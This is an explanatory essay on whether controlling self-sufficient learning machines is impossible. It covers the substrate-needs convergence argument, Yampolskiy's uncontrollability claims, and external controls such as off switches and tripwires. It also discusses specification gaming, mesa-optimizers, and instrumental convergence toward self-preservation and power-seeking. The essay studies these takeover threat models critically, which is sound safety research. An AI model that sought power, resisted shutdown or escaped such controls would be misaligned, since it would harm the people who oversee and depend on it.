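# Whether the control problem for self-sufficient learning machines is unsolved or unsolvable

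## The control problem and the claim that it cannot be solved

The control problem is how to keep highly capable AI, and everything it causes, within bounds that are safe for humans. Researchers have worked on it for about two decades, and most of them consider it unsolved but solvable, though very hard and perhaps too hard to solve in time. A small group of writers argues that no method could keep a self-sufficient population of learning machines safe for humans over the long term, whatever goals the builders gave it. They think solving the control problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and that more effort will not help.

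What people should do depends on whether the control problem can be solved, and how easily. Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out three cases. If AI safety is easy and existing techniques will achieve it, governments should leave the market alone. If it is difficult but possible, researchers should look hard for solutions and perhaps slow AI development to allow more time. If it is impossible, or unreasonably difficult, people should try to stop progress toward superintelligence altogether. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, noted that the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into technical research that assumes a solution exists, and asked whether a few million might go to investigating the hypothesis that none does.

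The question has become more pressing since then. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. Miotti (2026) calls for an immediate ban on superintelligent AI in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes the milder demand of review before development, and independent oversight, wherever the controllability of a highly autonomous system "is not obvious". If no such system is controllable, the review could only conclude that the system should not be built.

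### The background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition. Petillo's follow-up essay *Lenses of Control* uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The philosopher Forrest Landry, who originated the argument, distinguishes narrow systems, which respond within one domain such as medicine or a particular factory floor, from general ones, which respond across many. Ellen adds that the machinery must be able to operate and maintain itself without people, and the argument depends heavily on that condition. Superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI well beyond human ability. Petillo describes it as AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself, though still subject to physical law.

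Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, describes two families of proposals for controlling such systems, capability control and motivational control. In capability control, the builders restrain the system from outside by confining it to a restricted environment, fitting it with an off switch, or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivational control relies on built-in values, so that the system would not aim at harm even without those restraints. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that outside restraints are at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence.

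That is why so much research goes into alignment, which means giving an AI goals or values compatible with those of humans. Petillo lists the difficulties that researchers usually cite. A system may satisfy its objective as written but not as intended (specification gaming). It may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere (goal misgeneralization). Or training may produce a system that is itself an optimizer with its own aim (a mesa-optimizer). These are all failures to give the machine the right goal, and Petillo sees behind them an assumption that intentions define outcomes, so that if the most powerful agent around has a goal, it will be achieved within the bounds of physics. Landry and Ellen reject this assumption and hold that a superintelligence with good goals would still drift toward causing conditions in which humans cannot live.

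### Who makes the claim

Landry developed the argument in a large body of notes and dialogues. In March 2023 he explained it to the podcaster Jim Rutt in a conversation roughly transcribed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He claimed that it is impossible in principle to build in a constraint that would make a general AI act for the sake of humans, and that the AI is guaranteed to end up out of alignment with the interests of humans and all other life.

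One of Landry's dialogues, *No People as Pets*, reached a wider audience through a lay summary by Roman Yen, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*. The argument is roughly that silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need different environments, so a barrier has to separate them. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain the barrier, and it would have to hold perfectly for all time. Humans would have nothing of economic value to offer in return, whether labour, intelligence or reproduction, so the machines would have no reason to maintain it. A commenter called Linda objected that this leaves alignment untouched, because it shows only that a machine that does not care about humans will not protect them, which nobody in the field doubted. Landry answered that the argument goes further, because no form of control could hold back the divergence between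 two kinds of being with such different metabolisms. Later versions of the argument concentrate on this claim about control.

Ellen's post of 2 June 2023 brought the claim to the forums where AI safety researchers debate. Ellen, who organises research programmes in the field, credits Landry with all the technical arguments and describes the post as a translation. The post contains no formal proof. Ellen proposes to define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe", state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and derive whether controlling the system contradicts its staying safe. The standard of safety is deliberately low. The EA Forum reference page *Limits to Control* requires only that the conditions an AI causes stay within the range humans need for survival, not that the AI agree with human values at large.

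Petillo's summary followed on 7 March 2024. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true, aimed only to show that it is plausible, and had Ellen check the text for accuracy. Ellen has continued to revise the terms, and in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) he replaces "general AI", which he considers too vague, with "fully autonomous AI".

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. His 2020 paper focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never fully safe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs public arguments about AI risk premise by premise, lays out his comparison between guaranteeing permanent safety and building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that engineers would have to write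 the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it rewrote itself. His formal support comes largely from the theory of computation, where new results continue to appear, including the theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

The two lines of argument overlap, since Landry also appeals to limits on what one program can establish about another, but they model AI differently. Yampolskiy assumes a single AI for simplicity, on the ground that several would be even harder to make safe. Landry and Ellen treat even a single AI as a population of parts, and they think changes in that population over time will kill us.

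The programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), which Ellen helped to organise at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June, included both lines. The announcement treated the idea that people can keep enough control over AI as a hypothesis that needs serious investigation, and no longer as a given. The listed participants included Yampolskiy, Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

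### The argument in nine steps

Ellen calls the theory substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the machinery is made of. According to the theory, selection among machine parts pushes the whole toward the physical conditions those parts need, which are deadly to humans. As in biology, selection means that variants whose effects help them persist or be copied become more common. Petillo breaks the argument into nine steps, given here in plain words.

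1. Every system has limits on how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it. Sensors take in a small and noisy part of what happens, and every model leaves things out, so superintelligence is not omniscience.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, has effects that it cannot foresee. Unintended consequences are therefore certain even for a superintelligence, and Petillo expects the errors to grow as its actions come to affect the whole world.
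3. Some of those unforeseen effects will be parts that act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended. This is a claim about at least some of the newly learned or newly assembled parts, not about most of them.
4. Selection favours the growth-oriented parts over parts that serve the original goals. The advantage comes in degrees: a part with some tendency to grow does better than a part with none, and a part with nothing else does best.
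5. The control needed to preserve the original goals against this pressure is greater than the control possible for any system of any type. Petillo describes the gap as a difference in kind, which means that extra intelligence or computing power would not close it.
6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs with maximum efficiency replace the rest, in increasing proportion. What began as scattered deviation becomes the character of the whole.
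7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and carbon-based life are fundamentally incompatible. The manufacture of silicon wafers, for instance, takes temperatures and chemicals that kill humans.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life. Where the two need the same space or materials, the machines win.
9. The machinery therefore expands in the end until it has destroyed all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers first gave it.

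Petillo uses cancer to illustrate the middle of the chain. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and kill the host. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better than an immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its scale and complexity, since the answer affects how likely the outcome is, not whether it is plausible.

The nine steps do not require the AI to start out aligned. Petillo assumes good initial goals because an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone anyway, and this argument would not be needed to explain why. According to Petillo, ordinary alignment theory already has four requirements. Someone must know how to instil goals reliably and how to select goals that the AI's creators would find acceptable. The creators must then choose goals that are acceptable to humanity as a whole, and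 safe systems must not lose out to reckless ones. Proponents of substrate-needs convergence add a fifth requirement, that systems which start out safe stay safe at scale and over the long term, and claim that nothing can meet it.

Supporters and critics agree that the main dispute is over step 5. Ellen and others called it the crux in the comments under the summary, and Petillo's follow-up, *Lenses of Control*, singles it out again. One sceptic granted that small errors are nearly inevitable but saw no reason why they must compound, given how well engineers run complicated systems with backups and spare capacity. Petillo replied that this amounts to rejecting step 5, and conceded that if step 5 is false the conclusion does not follow. The summary does not prove step 5. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, Ellen did not provide one and said that people would first have to work through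 the shape of the argument and its premises. He did explain that the step depends on comparing the range of effects on which selection acts with the range that a control system can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. Selection acts on every effect that feeds back into the continued existence or increase of some part.

### Two conclusions of different strength

Ellen's *The Control Problem* draws two conclusions. The weaker, uncontainability, is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the long-run chance of human extinction from the machinery stays below an acceptable limit. (The field already used the word for the impossibility of keeping an AI inside a sealed computer, and Ellen acknowledges the risk of confusion.) The stronger, convergence on extinction, is that this chance necessarily tends toward certainty.

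Let P(T) be the probability that the machinery has caused human extinction by time T, and let X be the highest probability that people would accept. Uncontainability means that no one can establish that P(T) stays at or below X over the long term. Convergence means that P(T) approaches 1 as T grows without limit. For any X below 1, convergence implies uncontainability. Uncontainability does not imply convergence, because a machine might stay harmless forever even though no one could have known that it would.

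The two conclusions also need different premises. Uncontainability depends on limits to control. Convergence depends on those limits and also on selection with a consistent direction and an endpoint that humans cannot survive. Someone who doubts step 7 can therefore reject convergence and still accept uncontainability. Ellen considers uncontainability, the weaker conclusion, enough to settle policy, because the precautionary principle implies that nobody should come anywhere near building such a system.

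In theory, Ellen models the long term as infinite time, which gives no date. In practice, Ellen puts the period at decades to centuries, and cites an estimate by Landry that selection among the parts would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in under 500 years.

### Selection from outside and planning from inside

AI safety had a convergence argument before Landry's. Instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro advanced in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, is the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a wide range of other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives self-preservation as the most obvious case, since a dead agent can't pursue its other goals. Other candidates are gaining resources, gathering information and improving one's own thinking. An AI with almost any goal might therefore come to seek power as a means to it.

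Catastrophe does not follow from this alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many people pursue some money or influence but hardly any seek permanent control over humanity, so the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise about how much power an AI would pursue and at whose expense. Instrumental convergence also tends to come with a particular picture of the AI, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its other goals.

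Substrate-needs convergence doesn't depend on that picture, or on any plan. In *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), Ellen writes that instrumental convergence results from internal optimisation toward explicit goals, while substrate-needs convergence results from external selection for implicit needs. An AI that builds more computing hardware because it has worked out that better simulations will serve its aims is an example of instrumental convergence. In substrate-needs convergence, some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more such parts being made or maintained. Those parts become more common, even if nothing in the system represents this as a goal or registers that it is happening.

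Ellen's biological example is toxoplasma, a parasite that infects the brains of rats and removes their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite moves on to its next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, which has no strategy, yet the rat's behaviour helps the parasite reproduce. Ellen notes that the analogy is flawed in one respect, because a variant that spreads through the machinery this way need not harm its host and may even help it grow, in which case the host has less reason to resist.

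Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence the hidden complement of instrumental convergence. Petillo treats it more as an extension, in which the implicit pull toward expanding the artificial substrate eventually overrides an AI's explicit values wherever the two conflict. On either reading, better goals are not enough. A builder worried about instrumental convergence can try to give the AI goals that leave it no reason to seize power, but if Landry and Ellen are right, selection will change those goals too.

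## Unsolved and unsolvable problems

A problem is unsolved if nobody has found a solution, and unsolvable if no solution exists. Twenty years of failure can show only that a problem is unsolved. To show that it is unsolvable, someone has to prove that every possible attempt fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim". That qualification matters because a small change in the description can make an impossible problem routine.

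### Kinds of impossibility

A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) claims that solving the control problem is impossible in this sense. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than every human. Rudnick adds the premise that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who solved the control problem would then be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

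The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the added premise. Rudnick discusses a counterexample in which a fungus, though less intelligent than an ant, takes over the ant's muscles and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree. To save the premise, Rudnick restricts it to superintelligences. This excludes the counterexample but leaves little reason to believe the premise, since the definition of superintelligence does not settle who or what can limit one.

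Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. A spacecraft that travels faster than light involves no logical contradiction, but physics rules it out. Landry and Ellen's argument depends on facts about silicon, carbon and selection, so at best it would establish physical impossibility. One reader complained under *The Control Problem* that Ellen had promised logical necessity and delivered only a scenario that is "plausible given the way the world works". The complaint is fair, but a proof from well-tested physical laws would be enough to settle the matter.

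A task is computationally impossible if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, as Alan Turing proved for the question of whether a program will ever stop. People also use the term for tasks that a procedure could complete only with more time or memory than anyone will ever have. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems they consider relevant to AI by what goes wrong:

- **Deduction:** a fixed set of rules cannot prove every truth or decide every question.
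- **Induction:** a finite amount of experience fits many different theories.
- **Indistinguishability:** different hidden states produce the same observations, so more data does not help.
- **Trade-offs:** several goals are each attainable, but not all at once.
- **Intractability:** the computation is too large.

"Impossibility Results in AI: A Survey" concludes that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. A guarantee of 99.99% is not ruled out. The survey also lists the uncontrollability of AI, a result from co-author Yampolskiy's earlier work, but marks it as proved without full rigour and only "under degenerate conditions".

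Something is practically impossible when people lack the skill, time or money to do it, even though no law rules it out. Finally, some things are possible to achieve but impossible to guarantee. A thief may guess a four-digit code on the first try, but cannot guarantee it. Ellen's claim of uncontainability is of this last kind.

### Which designs the claim covers

Impossibility claims also differ in which things they apply "all" or "some" to. Let S(d) mean that design d stays safe, and let T be a test that takes a design and returns a verdict.

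| Claim | In symbols | What builders could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Some designs are unsafe | ∃d ¬S(d) | Choose another design |
| No test works on every design | ∀T ∃d: T fails on d | Choose a design that some test can handle |
| No sound test certifies any design | ∀d: no sound T certifies d | Build one and hope |
| Every design is unsafe | ∀d ¬S(d) | Build none of them |

The order of the quantifiers matters in the second row. "For every test there is a design on which it fails" does not imply "there is a design on which every test fails". The second statement is false for yes-or-no tests, because for any one design, either the test that always returns "safe" or the test that always returns "unsafe" is correct, though neither is useful.

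Builders want a sound test, one that never calls an unsafe design safe but may decline to answer. A theorem that no test works on every design does not rule out a sound test that certifies a great many of them. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Engineers can check such a program line by line, and he considers it fully controllable and safe. A superintelligence would be far more complex, but a theorem about all programs does not settle whether a particular program is safe.

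Ellen's conclusion about uncontainability belongs in the third row and the one about convergence in the fourth, with "design" restricted to self-sufficient learning machinery. Theorems that establish only the claim in the second row therefore need a further argument to support either conclusion.

### Three problems that turned out to be unsolvable

*The Control Problem* compares safe AGI with several goals that clever people long pursued before someone proved them impossible. Two of the cases below come from Ellen's list, and the third is from computer science.

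**Perpetual motion.** For centuries inventors tried to build machines that would run forever without fuel. Leonardo da Vinci was already mocking them in 1494, in a remark that Ellen quotes. Their repeated failures did not prove that such a machine was impossible, but the laws of thermodynamics settled the question in the nineteenth century. Energy is conserved, so no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. And no engine that runs in a cycle can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work. These laws apply to every machine, so a physicist can reject a new design without examining its mechanism. However, the laws rest on observation, and a single reliable exception would overturn them.

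Engineers gave up on perpetual motion and built better engines, and the same theory let them calculate how efficient an engine could be. An engine running between a hot source at absolute temperature T_h and surroundings at T_c can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work. With steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 62.5%.

**Hilbert's programme.** The mathematician David Hilbert wanted one system of axioms and rules that could settle every mathematical question, and a proof that the system would never contradict itself. In 1930 he declared, "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, any consistent system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute.

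Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about numbers could also be read as statements about what the system can prove. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so contradict itself. If it refuted G, it would assert that a proof of G exists when none does. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to rule out a refutation, but J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption in 1936. Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

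Ellen describes the lesson as the impossibility of "formal axiomatic systems that are consistent, complete, and decidable". As stated, this is false, because Gödel's result applies only to sufficiently strong systems. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has all three properties. Mathematics as a whole carried on much as before after Gödel's result, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen recovered part of what Hilbert wanted by proving that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle from outside the system.

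**Agreement among unreliable computers.** Suppose several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value by exchanging messages. One of them may crash. Every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), researchers had argued for five to ten years about what was achievable here. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that every protocol for this task might run forever without a decision. The version they published in 1985 became one of the best-known results in computer science.

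The difficulty is that the computers cannot tell whether another computer has crashed or is just slow. A situation is open if the group could still decide either way. Fischer and colleagues proved that at least one starting situation is open. If none were, some would lead to 0 and others to 1, and one could move between them by changing one computer's input at a time. At some step, changing a single computer's input would change the outcome. But if that computer crashed at the very start, the others would see the same thing in both cases and would have to make the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues also proved that from any open situation, some pattern of delays leads to another open one, though every message is still eventually delivered. Such delays can continue forever, in which case the computers never decide.

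Engineers get round the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. The proof covers deterministic protocols, in which the same inputs and messages always produce the same behaviour. In a randomised protocol, computers that cannot see enough agreement choose a value at random and try again. The protocol could in principle run forever, but the probability of that is zero. Partly synchronous protocols instead assume that messages will eventually start arriving within a time limit. Until then the computers may stall, but they never decide on different values. Cloud services and databases routinely use such protocols. However, even with reliable timing, agreement is impossible if a third of the computers deliberately send conflicting messages and the others cannot check signatures.

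In all three cases, the proof started from an exact statement of the goal and covered every possible method at once. Ellen's plan for the control problem requires the same. The case of the unreliable computers also shows that a sceptic will look for an assumption that engineers can drop. Landry and Ellen assume machinery that maintains itself without people, keeps learning, and has to stay safe over an unlimited period. Someone could accept their whole argument and respond by building machines that depend on human maintenance. Ellen would presumably be content with that, since the argument is about self-sufficient machinery.

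### What a proof about AI would have to show

*The Control Problem* quotes a 2006 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, says that an impossibility proof about AI would have to establish one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot copy itself onto new hardware, or modify itself on its existing hardware, in a way that is knowably stable and keeps the total chance of failure low over many rounds. The second is that nobody can knowably tie the AI's way of making decisions to the consequences its programmers intended, with a low total chance of failure, while the AI's model of the world keeps changing.

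In the mailing-list post *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky defined Friendliness, his early term for alignment, as a property that one can prove a self-improving system will keep. The proof would allow for some probability of transistor error, and the system would have to survive a single flipped bit. He cited Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a theoretical study of molecular machines, as a model. In it, Drexler combines unreliable atoms into a logic unit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

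Both of Yudkowsky's options concern what someone can know, so proving either would establish something close to uncontainability, but not convergence. Ellen's argument does not fit neatly under either option. Yudkowsky refers to consequences that the AI represents in its model of the world, while Ellen asks about lethal side effects that no part of the machinery monitors. An AI could keep its goals through every modification, bring about exactly the consequences it intended, and still change the environment in a way nobody was tracking. Ellen therefore has to prove more about the physical world than Yudkowsky asked for.

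Yudkowsky has never claimed to have such a proof. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that "impossible" can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that", and admitting that he had always used it in the second sense. His 2022 essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is one of the most pessimistic works in the field, but its pessimism is about practical obstacles. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thinks that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Researchers don't have that textbook, and they can't learn by trial and error, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone has to be safe on the first critical try. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

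He also sets a very low bar and would accept a powerful AI that carries out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Ellen's standard also allows some risk. Yampolskiy wants AI that is 100% safe and considers anything less insufficient when extinction is at stake. A proof that perfect safety is impossible would therefore rule out only Yampolskiy's target.

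### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think the control problem is solvable. He argues that all research on controlling advanced AI assumes this, yet nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument for it. Computer scientists normally check first that a problem does not belong to a known class of unsolvable problems, which is reasonable when such a class exists and the problem is well defined. But the usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it. Rudnick noticed that writers on AI who think the control problem is solvable propose methods, and that nobody argues for solvability on logical grounds alone. Requiring a proof of solvability before funding research therefore often means requiring the solution first.

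Yampolskiy makes a stronger case when he says that we don't know whether the problem is solvable. This counts against any confident claim that it is solvable, and also against his own conclusion in the same paper that it is unsolvable.

The best-known reply to the claim that safe AI is impossible is that the claim covers every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky (2007), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that human beings are minds too, and that some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. He also answers the common argument that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code to remove any constraint by saying that being able to change one's goals does not give one a reason to. For example, he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

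This argument works well against the claim that no mind could be friendly, but less well against Landry and Ellen. Their claim covers only machinery made of hard artificial materials, so a kind human is not a counterexample. Selection among parts also does not need a motive. Their claim is also about a design that keeps changing. If d_t is the version of the design that exists at time t, a counterexample must satisfy S(d_t) for every t, which is much harder than being safe on the day it is switched on. Such a design may still exist, but someone would have to find it among all the others and recognise it.

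Two decades without a solution seem to be only weak evidence that the control problem is unsolvable. Failure was certain if the problem is unsolvable, but it was also likely, say 90%, if the problem is solvable but very hard. Someone who started out 50% confident that it is unsolvable should then move to about 53% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45)). If researchers would have had an even chance of solving a solvable problem by now, the figure rises to 67%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the effort so far has been small and the problem looks hard. Ellen grants that flying machines and the control of a rocket's path to the moon also once seemed impossible. Petillo finds it suspicious that safety research keeps uncovering new problems and has no clear path forward, but agrees that this does not prove impossibility.

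Not everyone sees two decades of failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article disputes this optimism. Current models are also not self-sufficient machinery, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about Ellen's claim.

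### What "solvable in principle" means

Many researchers say that alignment is solvable in principle. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Ellen, posting as Remmelt (2025), asked them to explain the phrase. He wrote that they usually assert the claim in a single sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy: humans can align with humans, language models mostly do what people want, or engineers have solved other problems that seemed impossible.

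Only two other readers said what they took "possible in principle" to mean, and their answers differed. One took it to mean that the thing exists in the space of possible mathematical objects, whether or not humans can find it. When Ellen pressed, this reader narrowed the meaning to something that could run on a computer in the actual physical world. The other reader took it to mean that alignment is solved in some possible world that obeys the laws of logic. Suppose that people would have solved alignment only if Abraham Lincoln had survived 1865. On this view, alignment would still be solvable in principle, although nobody alive today could solve it.

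That second reading is too weak to be useful. The reader allowed that worlds with different physics might count, but perpetual motion machines would also work in some of those worlds, so being possible in this sense is no reason to fund research. The narrower reading, that some physically possible machine would stay safe, is at least a substantive claim.

Ellen defines alignment, in its minimal sense, as controlling the machine's parts as they change over time so that, with at least some guaranteed probability, they do not cause human extinction. Because this definition requires a guarantee, uncontainability is enough to make alignment unsolvable. It is not enough for a reader who asks only whether a safe machine could exist. Ellen and this reader could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether alignment is solvable in principle.

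Other writers question what should count as a solution. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, argues for aiming at superintelligent agents that do not go rogue and that deliver most of their benefits, without requiring perpetual control or safety at every scale of capability. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to waiting for a paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". People work on such problems continually and never finish. If alignment is like that, the lack of a permanent solution is unsurprising, but still worrying if one lapse could be fatal.

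Petillo offers a test for whether an apparent contradiction is genuine. People usually resolve a merely apparent one by thinking about the problem more broadly to find new solutions, or by breaking it into parts and looking more closely. The contradiction is genuine if the principles behind it are so comprehensive that neither approach helps. Heavier-than-air flight only appears contradictory, because a closer look at how wings push air downward explains how it works. Perpetual motion is a genuine contradiction, because energy is conserved in every gear as well as in the whole machine.

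Landry and Ellen's argument can still be challenged in both ways. One can take the broader view and ask whether advanced AI has to be self-sufficient at all. One can also look more closely and ask whether the effects that escape control are the same ones that selection would build on and that would harm humans. A machine could have countless uncontrolled effects, such as faint vibrations or a little waste heat, without any of them being dangerous. To rule this out, Ellen has to show that the limits on control apply specifically to the dangerous effects, for every machine that meets his definition.

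## What a self-sufficient learning machine is

Landry and Ellen's argument is about a kind of machinery that does not exist yet, which Ellen calls "self-sufficient learning machinery" in *The Control Problem*. Each word in that term narrows the claim, so the argument is not about a chatbot or a single robot with one plan.

### The definition word by word

Machinery is self-sufficient if it can operate and maintain its own parts without further help from humans. Ellen also rules out help from any other living thing that shares an ancestor with humans, so a chip factory that relied on yeast to make one of its chemicals would not qualify. Maintaining parts includes making them, because every part eventually wears out and needs replacing. An automated economy that could carry on without people would already be self-sufficient, even if it employed a million of them.

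Learning means that the machinery keeps adjusting its parts to bring about certain outcomes, and tracks those outcomes in more than one domain. A model whose parameters change only when human engineers update them does not learn in this sense. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen says that an AI that people keep frozen under guard no longer fits the definition because it has stopped learning. A factory that only built exact copies of itself would be excluded for the same reason. It probably wouldn't last long, since ores run out and conditions change.

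Machinery means connected parts made of hard artificial material that stays chemically stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in. The atoms in a chip stay where the manufacturer put them, while the molecules in a cell constantly move and react. Manufacturers can therefore standardise chips, so that a program runs the same way on chips from different factories. Unlike people, machines can also copy learned information in milliseconds.

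### A population of parts

Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because it is hard to say where one artificial agent ends and another begins. Networked hardware can swap parts, add processing capacity and copy its memories into other hardware, while humans can't do the equivalent with their bodies and brains. Two data centres that constantly exchange everything they learn could count as one agent or two, and little seems to depend on the answer. Ellen therefore describes the whole as a changing population of nested parts, from transistors and chips up to data centres, together with the mines and factories that supply replacements.

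A machine made up of a population of parts could still be a single agent. A human body is also a population of cells, which it keeps replacing, and it still acts as one person. Ellen also grants that machine parts depend on one another far more rigidly than animals in a natural population do, since one broken transistor can stop a whole circuit. Calling the parts a "population" does not settle whether they would evolve.

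Ellen also uses "code" more broadly than programmers, who use it to mean software. He means any stable arrangement inside the machinery that affects what it does, including software, learned parameters, the layout of a circuit and the shape of a sensor. He gives the example of firmware, which could count as either software or hardware because manufacturers fix it into the hardware during production. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the full set of genes, but no single part of the machinery holds all its code, so Ellen compares the total to the gene pool of a species. Two chips that run identical software but differ slightly in their wiring therefore carry different code, and a perfect check of the software would miss the difference.

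### How a machine can build a copy of itself

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could reproduce itself, which answered an old objection that no machine could. According to the objection, the machine would need a complete description of itself, and that description, being part of the machine, would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machine designs, explains that von Neumann's machine has three units and a tape of instructions. The notation φ(X) means a tape that describes a machine X.

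- The building unit A reads φ(X) and builds X.
- The copying unit B reads φ(X) and makes a second φ(X), without interpreting it.
- The control unit C runs the other two and puts the new tape into the new machine.

Now give the three units a tape that describes the three units:

(A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) → another (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C)

The machine reads the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the tape does not have to describe itself and the regress never starts. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

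Von Neumann proved that this works for a machine in an imaginary grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. He described a physical version only informally. It would float in a "sea" of spare parts, pick them up one at a time, keep the ones its tape called for and join them together. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, this model ignored force and energy, and nobody ever fully designed or built it.

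Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is also supplied with ready-made parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, shows why this matters with the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Reproduction is very easy for this robot because someone else has done nearly all the work. Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but how much a machine would have to make for itself is an engineering question, and the NASA study was one of the first serious attempts to answer it.

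### Material closure and the lunar factory

Material closure is the extent to which a system can make its own parts from raw materials. The NASA team distinguished it from energy closure (whether the system can power its own construction) and information closure (whether it can direct the work). A system with full closure still takes in sunlight and ore, but gathers them itself. The team measured dependence by dividing the mass of outside supplies by the total mass replication requires, so a fully self-replicating system scores zero.

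Closure is possible, since human industry makes all of its own machines, but the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Every machine needs parts that other machines have to make, so the list of parts can grow long. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds that the factory can't yet make. The designers must add rN kinds, then r²N to make those, and so on. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. If r is below 1, it ends at N/(1 − r) kinds, so 1,000 kinds with r = 0.9 grow to 10,000.

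Their test case was a factory on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took part in the study, describe a 100-ton "seed" with mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops for making and assembling parts, a central computer and a roof of solar cells. It would produce its own mass in new machinery each year. If the first seed took a year to set up and every seed then built one copy a year, there would be 512 seeds after ten years. If all the existing seeds instead worked together on each new one, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and 4 billion tons after 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. Freitas and Zachary call their figures crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle.

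The team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of the material it needed by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product. Full closure would require 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for the mix of 84 elements used in American industry. The team concluded that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

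Percentages by mass can therefore mislead. A factory that makes 96% of its own mass but no chips stops when its last chip fails.

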